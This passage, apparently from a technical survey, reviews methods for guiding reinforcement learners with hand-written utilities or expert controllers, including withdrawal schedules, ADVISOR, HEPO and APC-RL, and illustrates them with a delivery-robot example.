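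Yang and colleagues tested the ensemble in StarCraft battles between two small teams. R was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the hand-written reward counted only the damage an agent's team dealt, so it ignored survival. Agents that used this reward directly, alone or added to R, won about half their battles. Agents trained on R alone received too little reward to learn a good strategy. The ensemble won nearly every battle with both learning algorithms tested. An earlier method that also gives each agent two policies did about as well.

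The damage reward resembles a utility with a missing term, and this is one of the few experiments in which the biasing policy was good at the wrong task. The experiment covers only one small map and one hand-written reward, so it can't show how well the controller would work with many bad utilities. The deployed agents also keep the whole ensemble, so it is harder to rule out that a policy trained on a bad U will act again in an unfamiliar state.

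### When the utility policy sees more than the learner

A utility policy can also teach the learner bad habits if it has information the learner lacks, such as a map. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) show in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that a perfect imitator of such a policy averages the policy's choices over all the situations the imitator can't tell apart. They call the resulting difference in behavior the imitation gap.

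In one example, an agent faces four doors. The first has a reward of 1 behind it and a code that the agent can learn. One of the other three, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and the remaining two each give −2. An expert that knows which door gives 2 opens it. An imitator that doesn't know opens one of the three at random and gets −2/3 on average. Starting reinforcement learning from this imitator is worse than starting from scratch, because the agent has to unlearn the habit of guessing before it can discover the code.

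Another example places the agent in the middle of a line, with the goal at one end. The agent can see only one step in each direction. The best strategy is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 39 steps on average if each end is 20 steps away. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. Since the expert goes left in half the runs and right in the other half, an imitator chooses a direction at random at every step until it is next to an end, and needs about 381 steps on average to reach the goal.

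The gap can also mislead a learner that doesn't imitate. If an expert that knows the winning door acts during training, the learner sees door two opened only when the reward of 2 is behind it. Its critic therefore estimates that opening door two is worth 2, although the true average is −2/3. The learner has to open the wrong door several times before this estimate becomes accurate.

Weihs and colleagues responded with a method called ADVISOR. It trains an auxiliary network purely to imitate the expert from the learner's own observations. If this network can reproduce the expert's choice in some state, the learner imitates the expert there, and otherwise it learns mainly from the reward. The loss in each state is

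w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss), with w = exp(−αd),

where d is the KL divergence between the expert and the auxiliary network. Above a cutoff for d, w is zero. On the line, the expert always moves one way while the network gives each direction 50%, so d is log 2. With α = 4, w is then 1/16. Near an end, where the agent can see whether the goal is there, the network matches the expert and w is close to 1.

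Across ten small tasks, ADVISOR did better than imitation, reinforcement learning and common combinations of the two. But w measures only whether the learner can copy the expert, not whether it should. A utility policy that takes the shortcut on every trip is easy to copy, so d is zero and w is 1. The robot would imitate the shortcut forever and learn nothing from R. For a utility policy, the designer should therefore combine ADVISOR with a schedule that reduces imitation, or with a comparison of the two policies' rewards. A simpler precaution is to give the utility policy only the information the finished agent will have. In a two-dimensional version of the line task, learners did better with teachers that saw about as much as they did than with teachers that saw more.

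### A direct comparison

Most of these methods were developed on different tasks with different guides, which makes their results hard to compare. In 2026, researchers tested several of them with the same base learner (SAC), the same tuning procedure, and a million training steps per run. They used 100 random seeds on three tasks and 50 on the fourth.

The tasks were to fly a simulated aircraft in a circle, control the levels in four connected water tanks, regulate the zones of a glass furnace and make a simulated cheetah run. None of the controllers maximised a hand-written utility. Three were PID controllers, a standard kind of feedback controller that reacts to the size, history and rate of change of an error. The cheetah's controller repeated a fixed rhythm that the researchers had tuned on the task reward.

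The comparison included critic-gated learning, residual learning, and two ways of handing over control. These were the jump-start described above and what we call the one-off handoff, in which the controller acts alone for the first part of training and never again. The researchers also added a softened gate, which chooses between the controller and the learner at random but favours the one with the higher cautious estimate, defined as the average Q-value from several critics minus a multiple of their disagreement.

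The table gives the main reported returns. The quality ratio is the controller's return divided by the return that a learner without a controller eventually reaches. That learner had a negative return on the aircraft task, so the ratio there uses the best learned policy's return instead.

| Task | Controller | Quality ratio | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4,766 | 50% | Learner alone −6,099; residual 3,237; softened gate 9,318; critic-gated 9,499; one-off handoff 9,638 |
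| Cheetah | 291 | 36% | Residual showed a 9% shortfall |
| Furnace | 4,315 | 80% | Learner alone 5,405; critic-gated 5,413 |
| Water tanks | 246 | 98% | Learner alone 244.0; critic-gated 239.7 |

The controller made the most difference on the aircraft task, where a crash ends the episode and the learner never learned to fly well on its own. No method was best everywhere, and the researchers identified three ways the methods fail.

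The first is that the critic can stop learning about the learner's own actions. With critic gating, the agent takes the controller's action whenever it has the higher Q-value, and records only that action's result. The critic gets no new information about the learner's action in that state, yet the learner trains on the critic's estimate of it. With a good controller, this can continue throughout training. On the water tanks, critic gating scored 239.7 against 244.0 without a controller, a difference of under 2% (one-sided p = 0.031). The effect did not appear on the furnace, and the researchers then narrowed the range where they predicted it to quality ratios above about 90%.

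Softening the gate or using cautious estimates greatly reduced a related problem on the aircraft task. After 300,000 steps, a strict gate without cautious estimates scored 2,293. Cautious estimates alone raised this to 5,468, softening alone raised it to 6,109, and using both raised it to 6,230. But after a million steps, ordinary critic gating did about as well as the softened gate, so on this task the strict gate mainly slowed learning.

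Residual methods fail when the correction saturates, meaning it reaches its limit before it has fixed the controller's mistakes. On the aircraft task, residual learning scored 3,237, while the other methods that used the controller exceeded 9,000. It scored below the controller's own average, although a correction of zero would have reproduced the controller. The limit is an advantage when the controller is strong, because the agent performs well from its first step and the other methods need hundreds of thousands of steps to catch up.

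The one-off handoff starts the learner with a replay buffer full of the controller's experience, so a badly tuned controller leaves it with bad data and no further help. When the researchers strongly disturbed the aircraft controller's settings, the softened gate scored better than the one-off handoff (−4,745 versus −6,590), but both results were terrible. These runs were also shorter than the main ones, so the disturbance doesn't account for the whole drop from the main results.

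### Choosing a method

The researchers turned these findings into a decision rule.

| Situation | Suggested method | Method to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Quality ratio above about 90%, failure doesn't end the episode | Residual | Critic-gated |
| Quality ratio below about 60%, failure doesn't end the episode | Critic-gated or jump-start | Residual |
| Failure can end the episode | Jump-start or softened gate | Residual |
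| Controller badly tuned during training | Jump-start or softened gate | One-off handoff |
| Noisy observations or biased actions after deployment | Residual | None named |

A designer can measure the numerator of the quality ratio by running the utility policy before any training, as recommended, and recording its R. For the denominator, which is what the learner could reach alone, the researchers suggest an estimate from a trial run of about a tenth of the full training or from a published result on a similar task. If neither is available, they advise treating the ratio as low.

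The delivery robot's utility policy earns 0.8 per trip, and the best route earns 1.0. The ratio, 80%, falls between the two thresholds, a range the rule does not cover. The ratio also does not reflect the accidents, because R does not include them.

The rule comes from four simulated tasks, and nobody has yet confirmed it on new ones. All four had continuous actions and frequent rewards, so they don't cover the long, unrewarded sequences for which a designer may most want a utility policy. The disturbances were wrong settings, biased actions and noisy observations. None involved a capable controller optimizing the wrong goal, which a misspecified utility would produce. When a controller was badly tuned in training and conditions were also noisy after deployment, no method clearly outperformed the others.

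The researchers report that on the water tanks and the furnace, no method that used the controller clearly beat it within a million steps. In such cases, they recommend deploying the controller directly instead of training a learner. The water-tank scores support this finding, but the furnace scores are harder to reconcile with it, since the learned policies returned about 5,400 against the controller's 4,315. The two figures come from different kinds of average, and the controller's returns varied widely between runs, which may explain part of the difference.

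A high ratio also doesn't mean that the controller is close to perfect. The water-tank controller reached only 49% of the theoretical maximum return, and SAC did no better. Longer training or a different learner might still beat the controller, but the designer would need a reason to expect that before taking on the expense and risks of training.

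## Withdrawing the bias

A bias that speeds up early learning can lower final performance if it stays in place, as the constant kickstarting penalty did, so the designer needs a rule for reducing its strength. The rule can depend on elapsed time, visits to each state, measured performance, or a parameter that training adjusts. Withdrawing the bias too early returns the learner to near-random exploration before it can reach rewards on its own, while waiting too long keeps it repeating the designer's mistakes.

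### A fixed schedule

Suppose the utility policy controls the delivery robot on trip t with probability 1 − t/T, which falls to 0 over T trips. The expected number of trips under the utility policy is then about T/2. With T = 200, this policy sends the robot down the shortcut about 100 times, not counting trips on which the learner picks it. Each of these trips earns 0.2 less than the corridor would and carries the shortcut's accident risk, so doubling T doubles both the lost reward and the expected number of accidents from these trips.

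A one-off handoff after T/2 trips uses the utility policy just as often, but gives the learner no practice until the help has ended. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026), the controller comparison described in the previous section, tested gradual and one-off handoffs on the same tasks. With well-tuned controllers, neither was always better. The gradual version scored 818 against 774 on the running cheetah, and the one-off version scored 9,651 against 9,291 on the aircraft. When the researchers disturbed the cheetah controller's settings during training, the one-off version lost most of its score, and no other controller-based method dropped nearly as much.

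A schedule's length can also mislead, because the bias may stop being useful long before it reaches zero. In the task of making 20 correct turns in a row, suppose the utility policy chooses each turn with probability p, which falls linearly from 1 to 0. If the learner still turns at random, 89% of the successful attempts happen in the first fifth of the schedule, while p is above 0.8. A learner that has learned nothing by then gets little help from the rest of the schedule.

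The opposite happens with the KL penalty. The robot preferred the shortcut until the bias strength α dropped below 0.1. If α falls linearly from 1 to 0, it stays above 0.1 for 90% of the schedule. If α shrinks by a constant factor per trip, from 1 to 0.001, it drops below 0.1 after a third of the schedule. But it never reaches zero, so the designer has to set it to zero at the end.

*Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) compares four schedules for training a language model with guidance from a teacher model. The sums in the table were calculated for this report and assume about 300 training steps, a number inferred from the slow decay rate.

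| Schedule | Starting weight | Weight reaches zero | Sum of weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.002 | Never | 0.6 | Competitive at first, then an early plateau |
| Strong start | 0.02 | Step 200 | 2.0 | Low rewards early in training |
| Slow decay | 0.002 | Last step | 0.3 | Worse than ending early |
| Early end | 0.002 | Step 200 | 0.2 | Highest final reward |

The best schedule used the least total guidance and relied on the reward alone for the last third of training. However, the teacher was another model, not a hand-written utility, and the right time to stop the guidance depends on the task and, as the PIES experiments showed, on the quality of the advice.

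### Decay with visits

A schedule withdraws the bias everywhere at once, even in states the learner has never seen. Counting visits lets the designer withdraw it only where the learner has experience. Researchers developed this idea for Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many games from the current position. For each move i, the search records how many simulations used it, nᵢ, and their average result, vᵢ.

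Chaslot (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, added a heuristic score Hᵢ to the usual selection rule and called the addition progressive bias. The search picks the move with the highest

vᵢ + C√(ln nₚ / nᵢ) + Hᵢ/(nᵢ + 1),

where nₚ counts all simulations through the position and the middle term favours moves that the search has rarely tried. In Chaslot's Go program, Mango, the heuristic dominated for roughly the first 100 simulations through a position, balanced the results up to about 500, and mattered little after that. Relying on it early makes sense because the average of a few simulated games is very uncertain.

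Mango's heuristic combined a hand-written score for capturing and rescuing stones, a preference for moves near recent ones, and patterns learned from 2,000 professional games. Its top choice matched the professional's move only 23% of the time. Chaslot used it for progressive bias and for progressive widening, which starts with only the highest-scoring moves and gradually adds the others. Against the program GNU Go, the two techniques together raised Mango's win rate from 33% to 62% on a 9 × 9 board and from 0% to 48% on a 19 × 19 board. A heuristic that is usually wrong about the best move can therefore help a great deal if the search can override it.

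The speed of the decay depends on the divisor. In another Go program, MoGo, the slower-decaying Hᵢ/ln(nᵢ + 2) gave the best results, and the program won 62% of its games with this bias against the version without it. *Enhancements for Multi-Player Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nijssen and Winands) divides by the number of losses instead of the number of visits, so a move that keeps winning keeps its bias.

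For the delivery robot, let H be the original U, which is 1 for the shortcut and 0 for the corridor. If we ignore the middle term and the robot has tried both routes, it switches from the shortcut to the corridor once 0.8 plus the remaining bias is less than 1.0. The robot's trips have no wins or losses, so 1 − R can stand in for a loss.

| Bias on the shortcut after n trips | Trips before the corridor scores higher |
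|---|---|
| 1/(n + 1) | 5 |
| 1/(losses + 1) | 21 |
| 1/ln(n + 2) | 147 |

Dividing the bias by losses preserves the bias toward the shortcut here because the shortcut is a fairly good route. Favoring a fairly good option over a better one is the kind of error to expect from a plausible utility.

Nijssen and Winands also varied the weight of the bias, although their scores came from earlier simulations and not from a designer. In two-player Focus, a board game, the biased program beat the unbiased one in 66% of games at a weight of 1, but in only 47% at a weight of 10. In two-player Chinese Checkers, it won 83% of games at a weight of 10. They explain that a good move in Chinese Checkers tends to stay good in other positions, so scores from past games are more reliable. Both the weight and the schedule can therefore suit one task and harm performance in another.

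AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level, puts the prior into the exploration term instead. Its search picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c π₀(a|s) √N / (1 + n(a)),

where N is the total number of simulations from state s and n(a) is the number that tried action a. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the resulting share of visits to each action approximates the policy π that maximises

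Σ π(a)Q(s, a) − λ_N KL(π₀‖π), with λ_N = c√N / (number of actions + N).

This is a KL penalty with the prior as its first argument, as in kickstarting, but its strength falls roughly as 1/√N without a separate schedule. The exact solution is π(a) = λ_N π₀(a)/(κ − Q(s, a)), where the constant κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that this is essentially the policy that gives all actions equal combined scores.

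With c = 1 and the softened utility prior at β = 2, a robot that knows the true rewards takes the shortcut 35% of the time when N is 100 and 4% of the time when N is 10,000. With a fixed α, the share would not depend on N.

But the robot must try the corridor to learn those rewards, and a confident prior delays this. If untried routes start with an estimate of 0, the robot takes the shortcut about 70 times before trying anything else when β = 2, and about 15,000 times when β = 5. Grill and colleagues describe the same weakness in AlphaZero, where some actions need a large simulation budget before the search samples them. To fix this, they use the exact solution in place of the visit counts, which helped most when the program could run few simulations.

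These results come from planners, where a bad move wastes only computing time, and AlphaZero learns its prior instead of taking it from a designer. When a robot counts visits as it moves through the real world, each mistake has real consequences. The robot may also never see exactly the same camera image twice, so the designer would have to count visits to groups of similar states. Wherever visits stay rare, the bias stays close to full strength, even if it is wrong.

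### A performance trigger

A trigger withdraws the bias based on the learner's results. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, trained a learner partly to imitate a teacher and reduced the weight of imitation as the learner's performance rose relative to the teacher's. A linear schedule also worked well in their tests, so a trigger is not always worth the extra measurements.

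For the delivery robot, the imitation weight could be 1 minus this ratio, or zero if the ratio exceeds 1. The utility policy earns 0.8 per trip, so a learner that earns 0.6 has a weight of 0.25, and one that earns 0.8 or more has a weight of zero.

Other methods reduce or remove guidance when performance reaches a threshold. In *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the guide controls a random number of steps at the start of each episode. The upper limit on that number shrinks by a fixed amount after each round of training in which the average success measure reaches a threshold. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) switches off a robot's teacher once the reward exceeds 3. The threshold is 3 because rewards hovered around 2 in runs where the learner was stuck, and learning proceeded reliably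 above 3. Without such runs, a designer would have to guess the threshold.

A threshold set too high can keep the bias in place forever. Suppose the designer plans to withdraw the utility policy once the average reward reaches 0.9, and that it controls 90% of the trips until then. Even if the learner always takes the corridor on its own trips, the average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.82, so the condition never holds. The designer can avoid this by testing the learner alone and by setting the threshold no higher than the utility policy's average reward.

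Applying a threshold to too few trips can withdraw the bias too early, because the robot may pass by luck. A robot that chooses at random earns 0.6 on average, but it has a 30% chance of averaging at least 0.8 over three trips and about a 2% chance over 20. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* compared a moving average of recent test results with its best earlier value and shortened the guide's part when the two were close enough. It reports that a looser tolerance slightly lowered performance, possibly because the handover moved on before the learner had mastered the current stage.

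### A learned share of control

*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes the threshold by making the expert's share of control a parameter trained together with the policy. The method divides each episode into blocks of k steps. The expert controls the whole block with probability λ, and otherwise the learner does. In the main experiments, λ starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 0.7, so the learner always gets some practice. The method needs only the expert's actions, not their probabilities, so a planner that maximises U could serve as the expert.

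To adjust λ, the algorithm computes an advantage for each block: the discounted reward in the block, plus the critic's discounted estimate of the state where it ends, minus the critic's estimate of the state where it began. This measures how much better the block went than the critic expected. The algorithm multiplies an expert block's advantage by 1/λ and a learner block's advantage by −1/(1 − λ). Expert blocks occur with probability λ and learner blocks with probability 1 − λ, so these factors cancel on average and leave

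∂J/∂λ = Σ Γʲ E[A_E(s) − A_L(s)].

J is the expected return of the mixture of the two policies, the sum runs over the blocks j = 0, 1, 2, …, and Γ = γᵏ is the discount per block. A_E(s) and A_L(s) are the expected advantages of an expert block and a learner block starting in state s. The share rises when expert blocks yield higher returns than learner blocks and falls when they yield lower ones. The comparison is fair because the random draw does not depend on the state, so both kinds of block start from the same distribution of states.

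The blocks are necessary because the result of a single action depends mostly on the actions that follow it. If control could change at every step, a good action by the expert would often precede a poor one by the learner. Affinita and colleagues found that the gap between the two policies, relative to its noise, was close to zero or negative for blocks of one step. Longer blocks make the gap clearer, but fewer of them fit in a batch of fixed size. The best compromise in their tests was about 75 to 300 steps.

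If the algorithm only compared returns, the gap would be zero once the learner matched the expert, so λ would stop changing and the expert would stay involved. The algorithm therefore subtracts a penalty c_E σ from the gradient, where σ is the standard deviation of the block advantages in the current batch. The expert then keeps its share only while it outperforms the learner by a clear margin. Scaling the penalty by σ lets the same c_E work for tasks with different reward scales.

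In the delivery robot example, each trip is one block. At first the learner chooses at random and earns 0.6 on average, so the utility policy earns 0.2 more. With λ = 0.5, σ is about 0.32, and the default c_E of 0.3 gives a threshold of about 0.10. The gap exceeds this threshold, so λ rises. Once the learner finds the corridor, the gap becomes negative and λ falls to zero. The robot then has no more expert blocks to compare with its own, so λ stays at zero even if it fell too soon.

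The learner's usual update covers only its own blocks, so it would waste the experience from the expert's blocks. On expert blocks, the algorithm therefore raises the probability that the learner gives to the expert's actions, with weight c_I. This imitation ends when λ reaches zero. Affinita and colleagues kept the imitation term out of the update for λ. Otherwise, the update could raise λ only because a higher λ produces more blocks to imitate.

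### How well the learned share works

The tests ran each method five times on each of 34 simulated tasks, for 20 million steps per run. Twenty-five tasks came from DMControl, a collection of continuous control problems such as balancing a pole or making a simulated body walk. The other nine were MiniGrid grid worlds where reward is rare. All the methods used PPO as the underlying learner. The alternatives were PPO alone, PPO after a period of copying the expert, jump-starting, kickstarting, and the same block method with λ falling linearly from 1 to 0 over 1, 2.5 or 5 million steps.

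On DMControl, the learned share typically needed 4.8 million steps to reach 75% of the best final return on a task. Jump-starting, which also ties withdrawal to performance, needed 5.6 million, and PPO alone needed 10.1 million. The median speed-up over PPO on individual tasks was 2.55 times.

In MiniGrid, PPO alone reached the 75% mark on only three of the nine tasks. Copying the expert first was fastest overall, with a median of 4.3 million steps compared with 7.8 million for the learned share, but it failed completely on the two largest key-and-door mazes. The learned share had the best average final return.

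No single schedule worked across all the tasks. The table shows final returns on four of them.

| Task | Schedule of 1 million steps | 2.5 million | 5 million | Learned share | PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest key-and-door maze | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Lava crossing | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Humanoid standing | 36 | 35 | 35 | 993 | 936 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 697 | 690 | 693 | 661 | 754 |

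In the maze, the shorter schedules ended before the learner could find its way. In the lava crossing, where the expert earned only 0.15, the longest schedule did worse than the shorter ones, and the learned share did worse than all three. On the humanoid task, every schedule left the learner far below PPO alone. The schedules' length may not be the reason for these differences, because the schedules gave the expert full control at first, while the learned share started at 0.5.

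The cart-pole results give reason for caution about outcome safety. Affinita and colleagues conclude that their learner matches or exceeds PPO's final performance. This is true on average, but on cart-pole swing-up every method that used the expert finished below PPO alone, and the learned share finished 12% below it.

One experiment tested whether withdrawal responds to the expert's quality, using a version of the cart-pole task with sparse rewards. The expert was a planning controller whose internal model was given increasingly wrong masses for the cart and pole. With the exact model, λ reached zero after 9.8 million steps. With masses a tenth of the true values, it reached zero after 2.2 million, and the learner still finished above PPO alone. The controller's goal was correct throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how λ would respond to a wrong utility.

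The Frozen Lake test comes closer to that case. A point mass had to cross a 36 × 36 grid in which a third of the squares were holes, and with probability 0.3 it slipped, which turned its commanded acceleration by 90 degrees. The expert ignored the slipping and followed the shortest free path, which passed close to the holes, and it never reached the goal. In effect, it maximised a utility that left out the risk of falling in.

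The learner trained with this expert reached the goal in 98.5% of test episodes, compared with 28% for jump-starting, 4% for kickstarting and 0% for PPO alone. The learner kept the expert's general route but avoided the holes. Neither policy earned any reward at first, so comparing their rewards can't explain the early progress. More likely causes are the initial share of 0.5, which took the learner far along the route, and the imitation term. R could correct the expert's mistake because falling into a hole ended the episode without the reward.

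In further tests, with c_E set to 0, λ was still above zero at the end of training on 13 of the 25 DMControl tasks. Raising c_E to 3 moved the average withdrawal from 17.4 million steps to 0.6 million, which was too early. Returns were best with c_E at 0.3. Without imitation, the learner made almost no progress on the humanoid tasks. With an imitation weight of 1, it stayed near the expert's level on a task of spinning an object with a finger.

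The method needed no tuning for individual tasks, but some settings differed between collections. DMControl used blocks of 100 steps and an imitation weight of 0.1, while MiniGrid used blocks of 30 steps and a weight of 1. The researchers also chose the price and imitation weight partly by testing on some of the same tasks. Most of the DMControl experts were learned policies, many of them PPO runs stopped early, which may be easier for a PPO learner to imitate than a hand-written planner. The MiniGrid expert was a planner with added random errors. A misspecified utility instead makes consistent errors, as the Frozen Lake planner did, but that is evidence from only one task.

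### Withdrawal and the task reward

Triggers and learned shares both measure the utility policy by its reward under R. This works in the robot example because R rewards the corridor more than the shortcut. If R instead gave 1.1 for the shortcut, the learner would copy the utility policy and match its reward. The rule would then withdraw the utility policy on time, but the learner would keep the designer's mistake.

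These rules can also remove a good utility too soon. Suppose the designer knows about the accidents and writes a U that favours the corridor, while R still gives 1.0 for the corridor and 1.1 for the shortcut. Once the learner finds the shortcut, it gets more reward than the utility policy, so the ratio rule sets the imitation weight to zero and the learned share falls until the utility policy no longer acts. The rules therefore remove the only influence keeping the robot away from the accidents, and they do so faster as the learner gets better at maximising R. A fixed schedule doesn't depend on R and would keep the robot mostly in the corridor for longer, but the robot would still end up on the shortcut.

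## Recognising and repairing a badly specified utility

Withdrawing the bias stops the utility policy from acting, but the learner may already have learned the policy's mistakes. From here on, we assume that the task reward R is right and the utility U is wrong, whether because of a bad weight, a missing term or some other error. In the robot example, this means the corridor is the better route but U wrongly ranks the shortcut above it. The damage depends on how the learner uses U.

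| How U enters | What the error does | What the designer tends to see |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus added to R | Changes which policy is best | U keeps rising while R stays flat or falls |
| Potential-based shaping or starting values | Leaves the best policy unchanged but steers early exploration the wrong way | Slow improvement |
| Prior over actions | Holds the learner to U's choice wherever the difference in R is too small to override it | R levels off near the utility policy's own score |
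| Acting policy | Fills the training data with the utility policy's routes | A plateau at the utility policy's score, and repeated disagreement with the critic in the same states |

### Reading the symptoms

Each of these signs can have a harmless cause. Slow improvement may only mean that the task is hard. A plateau at the utility policy's level may mean that U is good, as with the water-tank controller, which already earned 98% of what a learner reached alone. Rising U with flat R is normal for a while if U rewards early steps and R arrives only at the end. It is a worse sign if U has levelled off at a high value and R still hasn't risen.

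Disagreement between the critic and the utility policy may come from errors in the critic, which tend to shift to different states as the critic gets more data. If U is wrong, the disagreement recurs in the same states after every round of training, because U's ranking of the actions there never changes.

The designer can often separate these causes by changing only the bias. With a utility prior at β = 2 and a bias strength of α = 0.1, the delivery robot splits its trips evenly between the two routes and earns 0.90 per trip. It earns 0.98 with a uniform prior at the same α. The penalty is equally strong in both cases, so the loss of 0.08 comes from U.

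### Constraining the learner to beat the utility policy

Some algorithms make this kind of comparison during training. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that a guarantee of an unchanged best policy is of little use if the learner never finds that policy. Their algorithm, HEPO, instead requires the learner to do at least as well as a policy trained on the hand-written reward. If J_R(π) and J_U(π) are a policy's expected returns under R and U, and π_U is the policy trained on U alone, HEPO aims to

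maximise J_R(π) + J_U(π), subject to J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_U).

HEPO trains the main policy and π_U at the same time. The main policy trains on the reward (1 + μ)R + U, where the weight μ is never negative. μ rises when the main policy earns less R than π_U, which makes R count for more, and falls when the main policy earns more. Each policy collects half of the experience and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more data than ordinary training.

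Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, using the carefully tuned rewards that came with the benchmarks as U. Training on R alone generally did worse than training on U alone, and potential-based shaping did no better than R alone. A weighted sum of R and U did slightly worse than U alone. The heuristic-guided method of Cheng and colleagues beat R alone but not U alone. HEPO had an estimated 62% chance of beating U alone on a given task, a modest but statistically significant advantage. The shaping result is partly due to the choice of potential, which was U itself instead of an estimate of future task reward.

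A second test came closer to the case of a badly specified utility. Twelve graduate students with varying experience each had a short time to write a reward for training a robot arm to open a cabinet. One group tuned their rewards by watching agents trained with HEPO, and the other by watching agents trained with PPO on the hand-written reward alone. Lee and colleagues then trained both algorithms on all 12 final rewards. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the benchmark's own reward gets 1.

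HEPO scored 0.94 and PPO scored 0.44, averaged over the middle half of the runs. HEPO was clearly better with 9 of the 12 rewards. Some of the students' rewards had poorly chosen weights, such as a penalty of 1 on the robot's actions where the benchmark used 7.5. Two had the wrong sign on the distance term, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

These results cover a single task. HEPO also had access to R, while PPO trained only on the students' rewards, so part of HEPO's advantage may come from R rather than the constraint. Two other methods that used R, potential-based shaping and heuristic guidance, scored 0.00. However, the comparison does not include the simplest control, a plain sum of R and U.

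The constraint also permits one of the failures in the table. The delivery robot's utility policy takes the shortcut and earns 0.8. Under R + U, the shortcut is worth 1.8 and the corridor 1.0, so the main policy takes the shortcut too. It then earns as much R as the utility policy, so the constraint holds and μ does not change. The main policy would take the corridor only if μ exceeded 4. A worse U can make the constraint even easier to meet, because a utility policy that always waits earns nothing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy.

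An earlier method, EIPO, requires the learner to do at least as well as a policy trained on R alone. This is outcome safety written as a constraint, and it would require the robot to earn 1.0. But this baseline is low wherever the unaided learner does badly, which is where a designer wants help. When Lee and colleagues used it in HEPO on a few standard tasks, performance dropped, sometimes below that of training on U alone. A designer could require the learner to meet both baselines, but that would mean training a third policy.

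### Learning how much of the utility to use

In 2023, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, had already tried to correct the hand-written reward itself. Their learner trains on a blend,

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s)R(s, a) + φ₃(s)U(s, a),

in which an outer loop adjusts the three functions φ. The inner loop trains a policy on the current blend. The outer loop then estimates how a change in the blend would change the trained policy, and moves the blend in the direction that increases R. If U misleads the learner, the outer loop can set φ₃ to zero or make it negative. It also favours blends that work with a small discount factor, because those tell the learner quickly whether an action was good.

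The experiments tested the method with good and bad versions of the utility U. In CartPole, where the highest score is 500, U rewarded actions that matched either an effective policy or a very poor one. In Mountain Car, it rewarded either a known good strategy or only high speed.

| How U enters | CartPole, good U | CartPole, bad U | Mountain Car, good U | Mountain Car, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
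| Added to R | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| As a potential | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned blend | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The learned blend avoided a collapse in performance when U was bad, though it performed slightly worse when U was good. The potential-based scores for CartPole look reversed because U depended on the action, and Gupta and colleagues do not describe a correction like the one look-ahead advice requires.

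The blend can also help the designer find the error. In a grid world, the goal was worth 100 and U gave a bonus of 50 for entering the centre square, so an agent could accumulate reward by circling there. The learned φ₃ turned that bonus into a penalty. A map of φ₃ therefore shows the designer where to recheck U. The method assumes that the inner loop settles on a policy for each blend. The experiments were fairly small, although one used a simulated running cheetah.

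### Choosing between a biased and an unbiased policy

Another approach leaves the bias intact and trains an unbiased policy alongside it. *APC-RL* (Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork, 2026) uses one policy that learns from scratch and one or more that start from a prior. A selector picks policy i with probability proportional to exp(Qᵢ/η), where Qᵢ is that policy's own estimate of its value in the current state and η sets how random the choice is. Every action taken becomes training data for all the policies.

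The priors in these experiments came from demonstrations. Each was an invertible function that turns random numbers into actions like the demonstrated ones, and a biased policy learned which numbers to feed in. Such a policy can in theory learn any behaviour, but in these experiments it could not overcome a bad prior.

In a maze with four possible goals, Rietz and colleagues supplied expert demonstrations for one goal and trained the learner to reach the other three. This resembles a misspecified utility because the prior works well for the wrong task. After 1.5 million steps, a learner with only the biased policy had a success rate of 0%, and one that imitated the demonstrations had 7%. The selector reached 100% after about 0.5 million steps, faster than learning from scratch. When the demonstrations were for the right goal, the biased policy alone was fastest and the selector came second.

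In a car-racing task with a prior built from a mediocre human driver, the biased policy alone levelled off just above the human's average score. The selector reached the best score, about 900, after roughly 30,000 steps, while learning from scratch took about 250,000. These experiments used only three random seeds.

By removing parts of their method, Rietz and colleagues showed how a learner can keep relying on a bad prior. When they replaced the selector with a trained one, it chose the biased policy early, because that policy was better at first, and then rarely chose the other. When the two policies did not share data, the biased policy's experience improved only that policy. Only the full method reliably reached the best score.

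Sharing data can't reveal the value of an action that hasn't been tried. If both of the robot's policies learn from 100 shortcut trips, neither has any data about the corridor. Rietz and colleagues expect their method to fail when several bad priors all lead to irrelevant places and the robot receives R only on success, because the value estimates then give the selector no basis for choosing. A hand-written utility with a sparse task reward could easily produce this situation.

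### Advice that seems harmless

*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) describes a sensible rule that caused an agent to loop. In a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, the agent has to climb ladders to reach the top level. The rule was to go up whenever it was on a ladder. The algorithm enforced this by raising the estimated value of going up until it exceeded that of every other action by a margin. Being on a ladder then appeared valuable in itself, so the agent climbed down in order to climb up again.

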